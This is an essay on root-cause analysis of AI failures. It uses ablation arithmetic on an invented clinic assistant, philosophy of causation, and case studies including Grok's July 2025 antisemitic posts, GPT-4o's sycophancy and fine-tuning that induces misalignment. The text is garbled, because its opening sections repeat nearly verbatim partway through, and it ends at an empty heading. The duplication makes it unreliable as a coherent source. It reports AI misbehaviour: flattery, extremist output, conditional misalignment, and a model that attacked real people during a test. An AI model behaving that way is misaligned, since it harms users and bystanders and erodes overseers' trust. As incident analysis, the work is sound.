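# Root-cause analysis of AI failures when causes are entangled

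## What removing one factor shows, and why the results may not add up

Root-cause analysis means finding out why something failed in enough detail to prevent it from failing the same way again. Investigators use it on aircraft accidents, nuclear plants, hospital deaths and software outages. NASA's practice is fairly typical. *Using Root-Cause Analysis to Understand Failures* (Chandler, 2004) describes a policy that requires accident investigators to identify the proximate cause (the part or code that directly failed), the root causes (the events, conditions or organisational factors that led to the proximate cause) and any contributing factors. If engineers repair only the part that broke, the root causes remain and can cause another failure.

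AI developers now face a similar demand. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for the most advanced general-purpose models promise, under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, to include a root cause analysis in their reports on serious incidents. The analysis must cover the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to those outputs, but the requirement doesn't specify a method. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) pointed out the same gap in an earlier draft of the Code.

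Investigators often remove one factor and see whether the failure goes away. Machine-learning researchers call this ablation. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits the name to Newell, who in 1975 borrowed it from biology, where experimenters remove a piece of an organism to learn what that piece did. Lawyers use a similar method, the "but for" test, to decide whether the harm would have happened without the factor in question. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance on serious AI incidents applies that test to direct causation.

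Removing one factor is an appealing test because investigators don't have to understand how the system works inside. They only have to run it twice, once with the factor and once without. The results are harder to interpret when removing one factor changes what the others do.

A *factor* is anything that could have been different and may have affected the failure. An *ablation* removes a factor, or replaces it with a stated alternative, and measures how the failure changes. That alternative is the *baseline*. For example, a chatbot can't run without a model, so "removing" a new model means replacing it with another, usually the previous one. The *background conditions* are everything the investigator holds fixed during the ablation. The measure used here is the *failure rate*, the percentage of test runs in which the failure occurs.

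### Model, data and deployment context

People usually trace an AI failure to one of three places: the base model, the training data or the deployment context. The base model is the general-purpose network a developer starts from. The training data includes the examples used for fine-tuning, which is further training that fits the base model to a job. The deployment context is everything around the trained model in use: its instructions, the documents it retrieves, its tools, the serving software, the users and the staff who supervise it.

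Ezell and colleagues divide the factors differently. They group training data, learning methods and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) as "system factors", and use "contextual factors" for the task, tools and information involved in a particular run. Their third category, "cognitive errors", covers errors such as misunderstanding a request, which arise from the other two kinds of factor and are closest to the incident. They acknowledge that the line between system and context can blur, and advise analysts to put a factor wherever that best helps them find a remedy. This is sensible for finding a remedy, but it means that the categories partly reflect how to fix a failure, which matters later when the question is what caused it. It is also practical to group instructions with the deployment context, because an operator can rewrite them without retraining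 the model.

Data and model are harder to separate than the list suggests, because training data affects behaviour only through the model it shapes. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on examples in which choosing by sex is normal, as in animal breeding, and then asked the models about fairness between men and women. Before fine-tuning, an AI judge rated between 0.6% and 3.4% of answers as misaligned, meaning roughly that they went against human values. After fine-tuning on the same examples, the figure was 29.2% for Qwen3-8B and 51.1% for Llama-3-8B. When the training examples instead encouraged people to keep and share research data, and the test questions concerned users' private data, the figure ranged from 11.9% to 31.2% across the four models.

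Each training example was appropriate in its context, so a reviewer would have passed the data. Bakman and colleagues conclude that inspecting training data alone is a poor way to predict how the trained model will behave. They designed the data to bring out the effect, so the percentages don't indicate how often it occurs in ordinary products. But the results do show that the effect of training data depends on the model being trained.

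### The clinic assistant

An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A clinic runs an assistant, built on a language model, that answers staff questions about medicines. After an update it sometimes gives unsafe dosing advice. Three factors changed in the update:

- **M**, the base model: a new one in place of the previous one.
- **D**, the fine-tuning data: a set that includes examples of answers users had approved, in place of a set without them.
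- **C**, the deployment context: new instructions and retrieved patient records, in place of the old arrangement.

Suppose the clinic's engineers can build every combination of the old and new versions of the factors, and test each one on the same dosing questions. In the table, 1 means the new version of a factor and 0 means the old, in the order M, D, C. Suppose also that the rates are exact, with no sampling error.

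| M D C | What is new | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | nothing (the old system) | 2 |
| 100 | model | 4 |
| 010 | data | 3 |
| 001 | context | 3 |
| 110 | model and data | 10 |
| 101 | model and context | 12 |
| 011 | data and context | 6 |
| 111 | all three (the failing system) | 40 |

The update raised the failure rate from 2% to 40%, an increase of 38 percentage points. The standard ablation starts from the failing system and restores one old factor at a time, leaving the other two updated. Restoring the old model cuts the rate by 34 points, to 6%. Restoring the old data cuts it by 28 points, to 12%, and restoring the old context cuts it by 30 points, to 10%.

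Those cuts sum to 92 points. Only 38 points of failure ever appeared.

Each cut correctly measures how much the failure rate would fall if we reverted that factor and nothing else. The mistake is to read the cuts as shares of the failure. Someone who ran only the model test could report that the new model accounts for 34 of the 38 points, or 89% of the problem. Someone who ran only the data test could attribute 74% to the data, and someone who ran only the context test could attribute 79% to the context. Together, these shares add up to 242% of the failure.

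The sum exceeds 38 points because most of those points depend on more than one factor being new. Reverting any of the factors involved removes them, so they are counted more than once. The new data (D), for example, has no single effect that holds under all conditions. With the new model and new context in place, reverting D lowers the failure rate by 28 points (from 40% to 12%). With the old model and new context, reverting D lowers it by only 3 points (from 6% to 3%). Statisticians call it an *interaction* when the effect of one factor depends on the state of another. Measuring how much of the failure is due to each combination of factors takes more tests than the three above.

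If the factors had not interacted, each would have added the same amount to the failure rate regardless of the others, and the simple method would have worked. On its own, the model adds 2 points to the old system's failure rate, and the data and the context add 1 each. Without interactions, the complete update would therefore have failed 6% of the time, and the reductions from the three single removals would have summed exactly to the rise. I think people assume this case whenever they turn an ablation result into a percentage of blame.

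## What removing one factor shows, and why the results may not add up

Root-cause analysis means finding out why something failed, in enough detail to prevent the same failure from happening again. Investigators use it on aircraft accidents, nuclear plant failures, hospital deaths and software outages. NASA's practice is fairly typical. *Using Root-Cause Analysis to Understand Failures* (Chandler, 2004) describes a policy that requires accident investigators to identify the proximate cause (the part or piece of code that directly failed), the root causes (the events, conditions or organisational factors that led to the proximate cause) and any contributing factors. If engineers repair only the part that broke, the root causes remain and can lead to another failure.

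AI developers now face a similar demand. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for the most advanced general-purpose models promise to include a root cause analysis in their reports on serious incidents. The analysis must cover the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, but the measure prescribes no method. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) had already pointed out that gap in an earlier draft of the Code.

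Investigators often remove a factor and see whether the failure goes away. Machine-learning researchers call this ablation. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits the term to Newell, who borrowed it in 1975 from biology, where experimenters remove part of an organism to learn what it did. Lawyers use a similar test, the "but for" test, to decide whether the harm would have happened without the factor in question. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance on serious AI incidents applies that test to direct causation.

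Testing a factor this way only requires running the system once with it and once without it, so nobody has to understand how the system works inside. The results are harder to interpret when removing one factor changes what the others do.

A *factor* is anything that could have been different and may have affected the failure. An *ablation* removes a factor, or replaces it with a stated alternative called the *baseline*, and measures how the failure changes. For example, a chatbot can't run without a model, so "removing" a new model has to mean replacing it with another, usually the previous one. The *background conditions* are everything the investigator holds fixed during the ablation. The *failure rate* is the percentage of test runs in which the failure occurs.

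### Model, data and deployment context

People usually trace an AI failure to the base model, the training data or the deployment context. The base model is the general-purpose network a developer starts from. The training data includes the examples used for fine-tuning, which is further training that fits a base model to a job. The deployment context is everything around the trained model in use: its instructions, the documents it retrieves, its tools, the serving software, the users and the staff who supervise it.

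Ezell and colleagues divide the factors differently. They count the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) as a "system factor", along with training data and learning methods, and reserve "contextual factors" for the task, tools and information in a particular run. They acknowledge that the distinction can be unclear, and advise analysts to classify each factor in whichever way best helps them find a remedy. Grouping the system prompt with the deployment context is also practical, because an operator can rewrite the prompt without retraining the model.

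Data and model are hard to treat as separate causes, because training data affects behaviour only through the model it shapes. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small open models on examples in which choosing by sex is normal, as in animal breeding, and then asked them about fairness between men and women. Before fine-tuning, an AI judge marked between 0.6% and 3.4% of the answers as misaligned, meaning roughly that they went against human values. After fine-tuning on the same examples, the rate was 29.2% for Qwen3-8B and 51.1% for Llama-3-8B. In a parallel experiment, with training examples about sharing research data and test questions about users' private data, the four models' rates after fine-tuning ranged from 11.9% to 31.2%.

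Each training example was acceptable in its context, and a reviewer would probably have approved it. Bakman and colleagues designed the data to bring out the effect, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary products. But a description of the data's effect is clearly incomplete unless it names the model.

### The clinic assistant

An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A clinic runs an assistant, built on a language model, that answers staff questions about medicines. After an update it sometimes gives unsafe dosing advice. Three factors changed in the update:

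- M, the base model: a new one in place of the previous one.
- D, the fine-tuning data: a set with examples of answers that users had approved, in place of a set without them.
- C, the deployment context: new instructions and retrieved records, in place of the old ones.

Suppose the clinic's engineers can build every combination of old and new factors and test each one on the same dosing questions. In the table, 1 means the new version of a factor and 0 means the old, in the order M, D, C. We assume the rates are exact, with no sampling error.

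| M D C | What is new | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | nothing (the old system) | 2 |
| 100 | model | 4 |
| 010 | data | 3 |
| 001 | context | 3 |
| 110 | model and data | 10 |
| 101 | model and context | 12 |
| 011 | data and context | 6 |
| 111 | all three (the failing system) | 40 |

The update raised the failure rate from 2% to 40%, an increase of 38 percentage points. The standard ablation starts from the failing system and restores one factor at a time, leaving the others unchanged. Restoring only the old model lowers the rate from 40% to 6%, a cut of 34 points. Restoring only the old data lowers it to 12%, a cut of 28 points, and restoring only the old context lowers it to 10%, a cut of 30 points.

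Those cuts sum to 92 points. The whole rise was only 38.

Each cut correctly measures how much the failure rate would fall if we reverted that factor and nothing else. The mistake is to treat the cuts as shares of the total rise. Someone who ran only the model test could report that the new model accounts for 34 of the 38 points, or 89% of the rise. Someone who ran only the data test would attribute 74% to the data, and someone who ran only the context test would attribute 79% to the context. Together, these shares add up to 242%.

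The sum overshoots because most of the 38 points depend on more than one factor being new. Reverting any one of those factors removes the same points, so several tests count them. For example, reverting the data (D) removes 28 points (from 40% to 12%) when the model and context are both new, but only 3 points (from 6% to 3%) when the model is old and the context is new. The data therefore has no single effect size. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the state of another, so the separate effects do not add up to the joint effect. Finding how much of the failure is due to each combination takes more tests than the three removals.

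The simple method would have worked if the factors had not interacted. Introduced alone into the old system, the new model raises the failure rate by 2 percentage points, and the new data and new context raise it by 1 point each. If those effects had stayed the same when all three changes were combined, the full update would have failed 6% of the time, and the effects of removing each change would have added up exactly to the total rise.

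Researchers know about this limit. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, describes the leave-one-out ablation, which measures a component's "contribution" as the gap in performance between the full system and the system without that component. The guide warns that a clean ablation does not show that the components are independent, and that experiments which vary one factor at a time cannot detect interactions. Even so, the word "contribution" encourages people to add the gaps together as if they were shares of a total. In a research paper, where ablation is mostly used to find which part of a new method produces the improvement, this misplaces a little credit. In a failure investigation, it can lead investigators to assign most of the blame to each of three teams.

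### What "entangled" can mean

The clinic's numbers are invented, but interactions this strong do occur. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of ordinary helpful chat and code with undisclosed security holes. They then asked the models open-ended questions unrelated to programming. With 20% insecure code in the training mix and a system prompt requesting the answer as a Python string, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. Without that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when the mix was 90% insecure code.

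An investigator who deleted the formatting instruction would see the failure almost disappear, and might well conclude that the training data was not a cause. Yet with the instruction in place, the failure rate rose with the proportion of insecure code in the training data. The base model also mattered. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes, then gave the test questions a similar classroom framing. GPT-4.1 failed on some of the questions, while GPT-4o's failure rate stayed close to zero on most.

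People also say "entangled" when one factor alters another, which is a different problem. In 2026 OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality option and a reward signal, which is part of the scoring that steers a model during training. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes the company as saying that later training can spread a rewarded tic, especially if developers reuse the rewarded outputs as training data. Because the reward signal can change the data in this way, deleting the signal afterwards would leave the goblins in the data. OpenAI filtered the data as well.

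The clinic table leaves this possibility out because it is set up as if an engineer could change M and D independently. In a real clinic, the approved answers in D would have come from some earlier model. With a different model, users would have seen and approved different answers. The investigator has to decide before running the test whether "removing the model" should also remove the data it helped produce.

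Causes can also be entangled because a company ships several changes together and nobody knows how much each contributed to a failure. This can happen even when the effects add up without interacting. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small training adjustments independently, then combines them into one model for evaluation. This update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together may have tipped the model into sycophancy, partly because a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.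 So OpenAI suspected an interaction, but the post doesn't confirm one or give failure rates for the separate changes.

Changes can also overlap without sharing a release date. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes complaints in spring 2026 about the company's coding tool. Behind them lay a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. The changes reached different users on different dates, and from outside the result looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. A separate change in how the tool displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, which made it harder to reproduce. (This is *masking*: one factor hides the effect of another.)

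The instruction about short answers was released alongside a new model, Opus 4.7, so users who noticed worse code could have blamed either. Anthropic separated the two by removing lines from the system prompt and testing on both the new model and its predecessor. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for each model. This is decent evidence that the instruction could cause harm without the new model, but weaker evidence that it did so by itself, because Anthropic also found that it hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

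### Cause, fix and responsibility

A failure investigation usually has to determine what caused the failure, what would fix it, and who should answer for it. Root-cause analysis encourages people to treat the first two as one question. Chandler describes it as a method for identifying the root causes of an outcome and the actions sufficient to prevent it from recurring. The cause and the fix are nearly the same in a machine with one worn shaft, but they often differ in AI systems.

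A fix can work without identifying the cause. OpenAI traced the goblins to training, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, so the developers added an instruction to the prompt in its coding product. The instruction reduced the symptom, but that doesn't show that the old prompt had caused the goblins. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the harm and began a full rollback to the earlier model on Monday. The rollback was an excellent fix, but it reversed every change in the update at once, so it did little to show which changes had caused the problem.

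The clinic faces the same choice. Reverting the model is the single change that lowers the rate most, to 6%, but it may take weeks. Restoring the old instructions and records could be done in an afternoon and would lower the rate to 10%. Doing that first might be right, but it wouldn't show whether the context was the main cause, or whether the failure had a main cause at all.

Responsibility depends on facts that failure rates don't measure, such as who knew what, who had the power to stop the release, and what each party had agreed to check. The European Commission's code also separates reporting from responsibility, since reporting a serious incident under it is not an admission of wrongdoing. In the sycophancy case, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before launch that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the other tests and early users' feedback were positive,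 and later called that decision wrong. The company accepted responsibility for the decision to launch, which was not one of the training changes that an engineer could have reverted one by one.

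## State the failure and what it is being compared with

The clinic's engineers can't test anything until they have written down what went wrong and what should have happened instead. "The assistant gave unsafe advice" is too vague. An ablation compares two systems, so the engineers can use it to answer a question such as "Why did the assistant fail 40% of the time rather than 10%, given that it had the new instructions and records rather than the old ones?" Philosophers call this a contrastive question. It compares both the effect and the cause with an alternative, and changing either alternative can change which factor appears to be the cause.

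### The baseline for the cause

Historians often argue about which cause mattered most, for example whether Rome fell more because of barbarian invasions or because of internal decay. Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, asked what such a claim means and proposed a definition. The strength of a cause C with respect to an effect E is:

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

- E is the effect, measured as an amount. For an event that either happens or doesn't, E is its probability. In the clinic, E is the failure rate.
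- C₁ is the actual state of the cause, such as the new instructions and records.
- C₀ is the baseline, such as the old instructions and records.
- W is the background conditions, which must be the same in both terms.

The difference is exactly what an ablation measures. For the clinic's deployment context it is 40 − 10, or 30 points.

Northcott uses a kicked ball to explain why W must be constant. If a gust of wind blows up at the moment of the kick, the ball's acceleration reflects both the kick and the gust, and nobody can tell how much the kick contributed. Records collected outside an experiment often have this problem. In London's cholera epidemic of 1849, people living on higher ground caught the disease less often because their water was cleaner, not because of the elevation. Someone investigating an AI failure by comparing June's logs with July's can likewise blame the wrong cause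 if users were asking different questions in July.

The investigator chooses which effect to measure, how to divide the causes into factors, and which baseline to use. The background conditions and the actual level of the effect are facts to be discovered. Northcott thinks the formula's second term also has a factual value, even though it describes something that never happened. He compares causal strength to a compass bearing, which depends on a reference point but isn't a matter of opinion once that point is fixed.

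Historians can seldom find out what would have happened in the comparison case. They cannot, for example, rerun Iraq's history without sanctions and count the children who died. But if someone kept a copy of the old instructions, the clinic's engineers can reinstall them and count the failures.

Choosing the effect also means choosing which cases to count. Northcott notes that his own risk of cancer looks low if he groups himself with thin people who live healthily, and high if he groups himself with men who have a family history of the disease. The clinic's engineers tested only dosing questions. If they had tested every question that staff ask, many of which are about storage or stock, all the failure rates would have been lower and the differences between them smaller.

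The baseline usually causes more trouble, because people often leave it unstated. As Northcott says, the effect of bringing on a substitute depends on which player comes off. Likewise, the effect of sanctions on Iraq depends on whether the alternative was milder sanctions, no sanctions, development aid or military action.

Suppose the company that wrote the clinic's new instructions objects to the 30-point figure. It says hardly anyone still uses arrangements like the old ones, and proposes comparing the new context with a template that many clinics use today. The engineers install the template, keep the new model and the new data, and find a failure rate of 36%. Compared with the template, the new context makes a difference of only 4 points.

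| Baseline for the context | Failure rate with the baseline (%) | Difference made by the new context (points) |
|---|---|---|
| the clinic's old instructions and records | 10 | 30 |
| the common template | 36 | 4 |

Both figures are correct. With the old arrangement as the baseline, the context matters slightly more than the data, which makes a difference of 28 points. With the template as the baseline, the context matters far less. The failing system and the test questions are the same in both cases.

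The old arrangement is the right baseline for explaining why the assistant got worse after the update. The template is a better baseline for finding out whether the new instructions were worse than ordinary practice, which is probably what the company cares about. A report that says only "the instructions had a small effect" omits the investigator's most important choice, which was the baseline.

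### The baseline for the effect

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed a bank, he supposedly replied, "Because that's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed a bank rather than some other business, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

Northcott uses the joke to show that his formula needs a second contrast. A full causal explanation has the form "C₁ rather than C₀ explains E₁ rather than E₀", where E₁ is what happened and E₀ is the outcome it is being compared with. The explanation succeeds if putting the baseline cause in place would have produced the baseline outcome:

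E(C₀ & W) = E₀

The clinic's factors often fail this strict condition. No single factor explains why the assistant fails 40% of the time rather than 2%, as the old system did. Reverting only the model lowers the failure rate to 6%, reverting only the context lowers it to 10%, and reverting only the data lowers it to 12%, so getting back to 2% would require reverting more than one factor.

The clinic might instead ask why the rate is 40% rather than something it can tolerate. If it tolerates anything up to 10%, the model and the context each explain the failure, because reverting either one would have kept the rate within the limit. Reverting the data would not have, so the data doesn't explain it. If the clinic lowers the limit to 8%, the context no longer explains the failure and only the model does, even though no failure rate has changed.

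The same thing happens with a single bad answer. Suppose a nurse asks how much of a medicine to give a child, and the assistant replies with the adult dose. An investigator who asks why it gave the adult dose rather than the child's may find that the retrieved record left out the patient's age. Another who asks why it gave a dose at all, rather than asking for the age or telling the nurse to check with a pharmacist, may find a better explanation in fine-tuning data that rewarded confident replies. The two may then disagree about the cause without noticing that they are answering different questions.

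### Which causes are worth naming

Even after an investigator has settled both contrasts, there are usually far too many causes to list. For example, the nurse wouldn't have received the bad answer if she had been off sick that day, but nobody would report her being at work as a cause of the incident.

The historian Carr made this point with the example of a road death in *What Is History*, a book of lectures published in 1961. Jones is driving home from a party after drinking more than usual. His brakes are defective, although a garage overhauled the car a week earlier. At a blind corner he hits and kills Robinson, who is crossing the road to buy cigarettes. The inquiry considers the drink, the brakes and the corner. Two men then interrupt to argue that Robinson died because he had run out of cigarettes, since otherwise he wouldn't have been crossing the road. Carr concedes that their logic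 is perfect but dismisses their explanation.

Carr's reason is that people look for causes with some end in view, in this case fewer road deaths. Less drunk driving, stricter brake checks or better-designed roads might serve that end, but stopping people from smoking wouldn't. He calls the first kind of cause "rational", because its lessons apply to other cases, and the second kind "accidental". He accepts that accidental causes have real effects, and that choosing between causes in this way involves value judgements.

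The test rules out the cigarettes but doesn't choose among the other three causes, since the police can act on the drink, the garage on the brakes and the road authority on the corner. The test also makes the choice of causes depend on which remedies people have in mind. That is reasonable for prevention, but an investigator who wants to know how the failure happened may need to include causes that nobody can change.

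The philosopher Michael Oakeshott attacked the approach more broadly. According to *History and causality* (2014), he mocked Carr's claim that history is the study of causes and accused Carr of distorting the past to suit the present. The essay *History and Causality. Notorious E. H. Carr* quotes his complaint that Carr wanted historians to settle the meaning of events before they began their research. An AI company could misuse Carr's test in this way. If it has already decided to rewrite only prompts, it will tend to find that prompts are the causes that matter.

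The essay defends Carr by making his test independent of anyone's purposes. A drunk driver could have killed somebody on many other evenings, whether or not Robinson wanted cigarettes. Wanting cigarettes leads to a death only if something dangerous, such as a drunk driver, is already on the road. So the link between drunk driving and death holds under a wider range of conditions, which an investigator can check. This seems to me the most useful version of the test for AI, because engineers can rerun a system with different users and questions and see whether a factor still matters.

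The essay also finds an inconsistency in Carr's view. He dismissed the "might-have-beens" of history as a parlour game, yet he accepted one himself when he agreed that Robinson would have lived if he hadn't run out of cigarettes. The claim that better brakes would reduce deaths is also a might-have-been. Northcott's formula avoids the problem by explicitly comparing what happened with what didn't.

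Lawyers shorten the list differently. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people usually reserve the word "cause" for deliberate human acts and for abnormal conditions, those that depart from the usual course of things. A building can't burn without oxygen, but oxygen is always there, so people treat it as a condition and blame the dropped cigarette. In a factory that keeps oxygen out of a process for safety, an oxygen leak could be the cause of a fire.

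The "but for" test can't make this distinction, because the fire wouldn't have happened without the oxygen either. It also can't measure importance. Northcott compares a necessary cause that raises the probability of an event from 0 to 0.1 with an unnecessary one that raises it from 0.1 to 0.9. Only the first passes the test, but the second makes a much bigger difference.

Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, connects normality to his formula. People call a gas leak a more important cause of a fire than oxygen because they are comparing the building with ordinary buildings, which have oxygen but no leak. He adds that something always present, such as gravity, keeps its causal strength, but people leave it out because mentioning it wouldn't help.

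What counts as abnormal depends on the comparison. Hart and Honoré gave the example of a man with a stomach ulcer who gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips because she is comparing this meal with his other meals, after which he felt fine. His doctor, comparing him with other people who can eat parsnips without trouble, blames the ulcer. An investigator who swaps the prompt and keeps the model is making the wife's comparison, and one who keeps the prompt and swaps the model is making the doctor's.

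### Are deeper causes more important?

Northcott argues that there is no general reason to think a cause matters more because it is further back. The phrase "root cause" suggests otherwise, and in AI that assumption would usually favour the model's training over the instructions it received later.

Imagine a government with 30 possible policies, 5 of them radical and 25 conventional. Investors threaten to withhold their money if the government chooses a radical policy, which leaves the 25. A minister, who is as radical as the threat allows, then picks one. Some political theorists would say that the threat is what really determined the policy, because it set the limits within which the minister chose. Northcott, who adapted the example from earlier work by Sober, Wright and Levine, replies that it depends on what the policy is being compared with:

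- Why did the government adopt this policy rather than a radical one? Because of the threat. Without it, the minister would have chosen a radical policy. Replacing the minister with another radical would have changed nothing, since the threat would still have applied.
- Why did the government adopt this policy rather than one of the other 24? Because of the minister. The other minister would have preferred a different conventional policy, whereas removing the threat would have led to a radical one.

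The threat cut the options from 30 to 25, and the minister then cut them from 25 to 1. This suggests that a later step can matter more than the first.

Northcott thinks a deeper cause isn't stronger just because it produced a later one. If removing either cause would have prevented the outcome, the two are equally strong. A. H. M. Jones, a historian of Rome, argued that barbarian invasions were the primary cause of Rome's fall because they partly caused the internal decay, an inference Northcott considers faulty.

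Deeper causes matter more for some questions, especially about the long run. Northcott supposes that growing middle-class wealth spreads a belief in political rights, which leads to democratic reform. Without the belief, there would have been no reform in the short run. But a change in belief without a change in wealth would eventually fade, so wealth better explains why reform happened over a longer period.

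This justifies root-cause analysis better than the idea that deep causes are always stronger. NASA's investigators and the OpenAI staff who traced the goblins to training both wanted to stop a failure from recurring, so they were asking about the long run.

### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies on the social network X. It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

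xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, gave three different explanations within a week. CBS News reported that the posts came from Grok 3, and quoted an xAI statement of 9 July saying that users' activity helped it update the model "where training could be improved". PolitiFact notes that on the same day Musk blamed the model's behaviour towards users, writing that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (KOST 103.5, 2025) quotes a later apology, which gave the root cause as an update to a "code path upstream of the @grok bot" that was "independent of the underlying language model".

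The website *groks instructies* reproduces the company's full account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update accidentally added a set of deprecated instructions (old ones marked for removal) to Grok's existing ones. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off on X at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update.

xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find out which of the eleven lines in the old instructions mattered, and named three. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending people who are politically correct, another to understand a post's tone and context and reflect them in its reply, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging. According to xAI, these lines led the bot to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hate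 speech. The company deleted the instructions and reran simulations of the threads that had triggered the posts.

This reasonably explains why Grok behaved this way on 8 July rather than 7 July. In Northcott's terms, C₁ is the prompt with the old lines and C₀ is the prompt without them, while Grok 3 and the users of X belong to W. The timing fits, and ablation is the right kind of test. But the statement gives no failure rates. It also omits whether the engineers removed the lines one at a time or together, so readers can't tell whether any of the three would have been enough by itself.

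The claim of independence is harder to assess because it can mean two things. If xAI meant that the update of 7 July didn't alter the language model, the claim is probably true, and it explains why the fix didn't include replacing the model. But readers could easily take it to mean that the model made no difference to the outcome. The ablations can't support the second reading, because they kept the model fixed as a background condition.

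At least four questions about the posts need separate tests:

| Question | What to change | What to hold fixed | What xAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why 8 July rather than 7 July? | the added instructions | the model and the users' posts | ablations that picked out three lines |
| Why July rather than June? | any other recent changes | the users' posts | no test |
| Why did this model react so badly to those lines? | the model | the instructions and the users' posts | no test |
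| Why did Grok answer some posts this way and not others? | the users' posts | the model and the instructions | Musk's remark about compliance, with no test |

The second question arises because 7 July may be too late a baseline. The senators' letter points out that Musk had announced a significantly improved Grok on 4 July. *No, Grok, No*, by thezvi, gives examples of Grok's political answers from around that time, including one saying that electing more Democrats would be detrimental. The upgrade is a possible cause if the baseline is June, but only background if it is 7 July. The word "deprecated" also implies that the old lines had been used before. If Grok had run with them earlier without praising Hitler, something else must have changed as well, whether in the model, the rest of the prompt or the users' behaviour.

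There is some evidence on this for one of the eleven lines. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* found an instruction to be "extremely skeptical" in a prompt xAI published on 16 May. That line alone can't explain why the episode happened in July rather than May, and it isn't among the three that xAI named.

The word "independent" tends to hide the question of why this model reacted so badly. To answer it, xAI could have given the same instructions and threads to an earlier Grok or to another company's model. If the other model had declined to praise Hitler, Grok 3 would have made a large difference relative to that baseline, and both Grok 3 and the three lines would be strong causes of the same posts. If the other model had behaved just as badly, the lines would look dangerous for chatbots in general.

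Outside evidence suggests that the choice of model could have mattered, but none of it comes from this test. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, held more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025, according to JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem*. *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* (Swindle, 2026) reports that the models differed widely, with Anthropic's Claude first and Grok last. But the chats took place after the incident and didn't use xAI's deleted instructions.

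A CNN reporter also got Grok to adopt a white nationalist tone by asking it to, though this took some trying, according to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment*. The model could therefore produce such material on request, but this doesn't show that three vague lines about tone and candour would be enough to elicit it. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of conversations with Grok on X, includes an exchange in which a user swears at the bot and it swears back while correctly explaining a scientific point. Grok can therefore mirror a user's tone without producing extremist content. One exchange can't show how often this happens, or whether the mirroring came from the model or its instructions.

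Musk's explanation concerns the users. In The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025), the law professor Nate Persily similarly asked whether the posts came from mass prodding by users or from flawed instructions. Prodding can't fully explain them, because Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. Even where users did provoke the bot, hostile posts are normal on X, and xAI says it tests Grok against the range of personas found there. By Hart and Honoré's standard, provocation on X is therefore closer to a background condition, like the oxygen in a fire, than to a cause, like the dropped cigarette.

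Investigators can examine both the circumstances and the model in the same inquiry. The UK's AI Security Institute did this after Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked real people during a security test in July 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in simulation, changed the information available to the model, and then tested other models in its place. Most of these models also attacked in at least some versions of the simulation. This made it much harder to attribute the incident to a peculiarity of one model, though the models differed in how they reasoned about the situation.

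Grok also shows why the description of a failure needs to be precise. About a week after the incident, xAI found that its newer model, Grok 4, would search the web when users asked for its surname. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the searches had picked up a viral meme about "MechaHitler". Someone who had recorded the original failure as "Grok calls itself MechaHitler" would have thought the failure had returned and deleting the three lines hadn't worked. Recording it as "Grok adopts the extremism of the thread it is replying to" would have made it clear that this was a different failure and that web search was the place to look.

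## Decide what it means to remove the model, the data or the context

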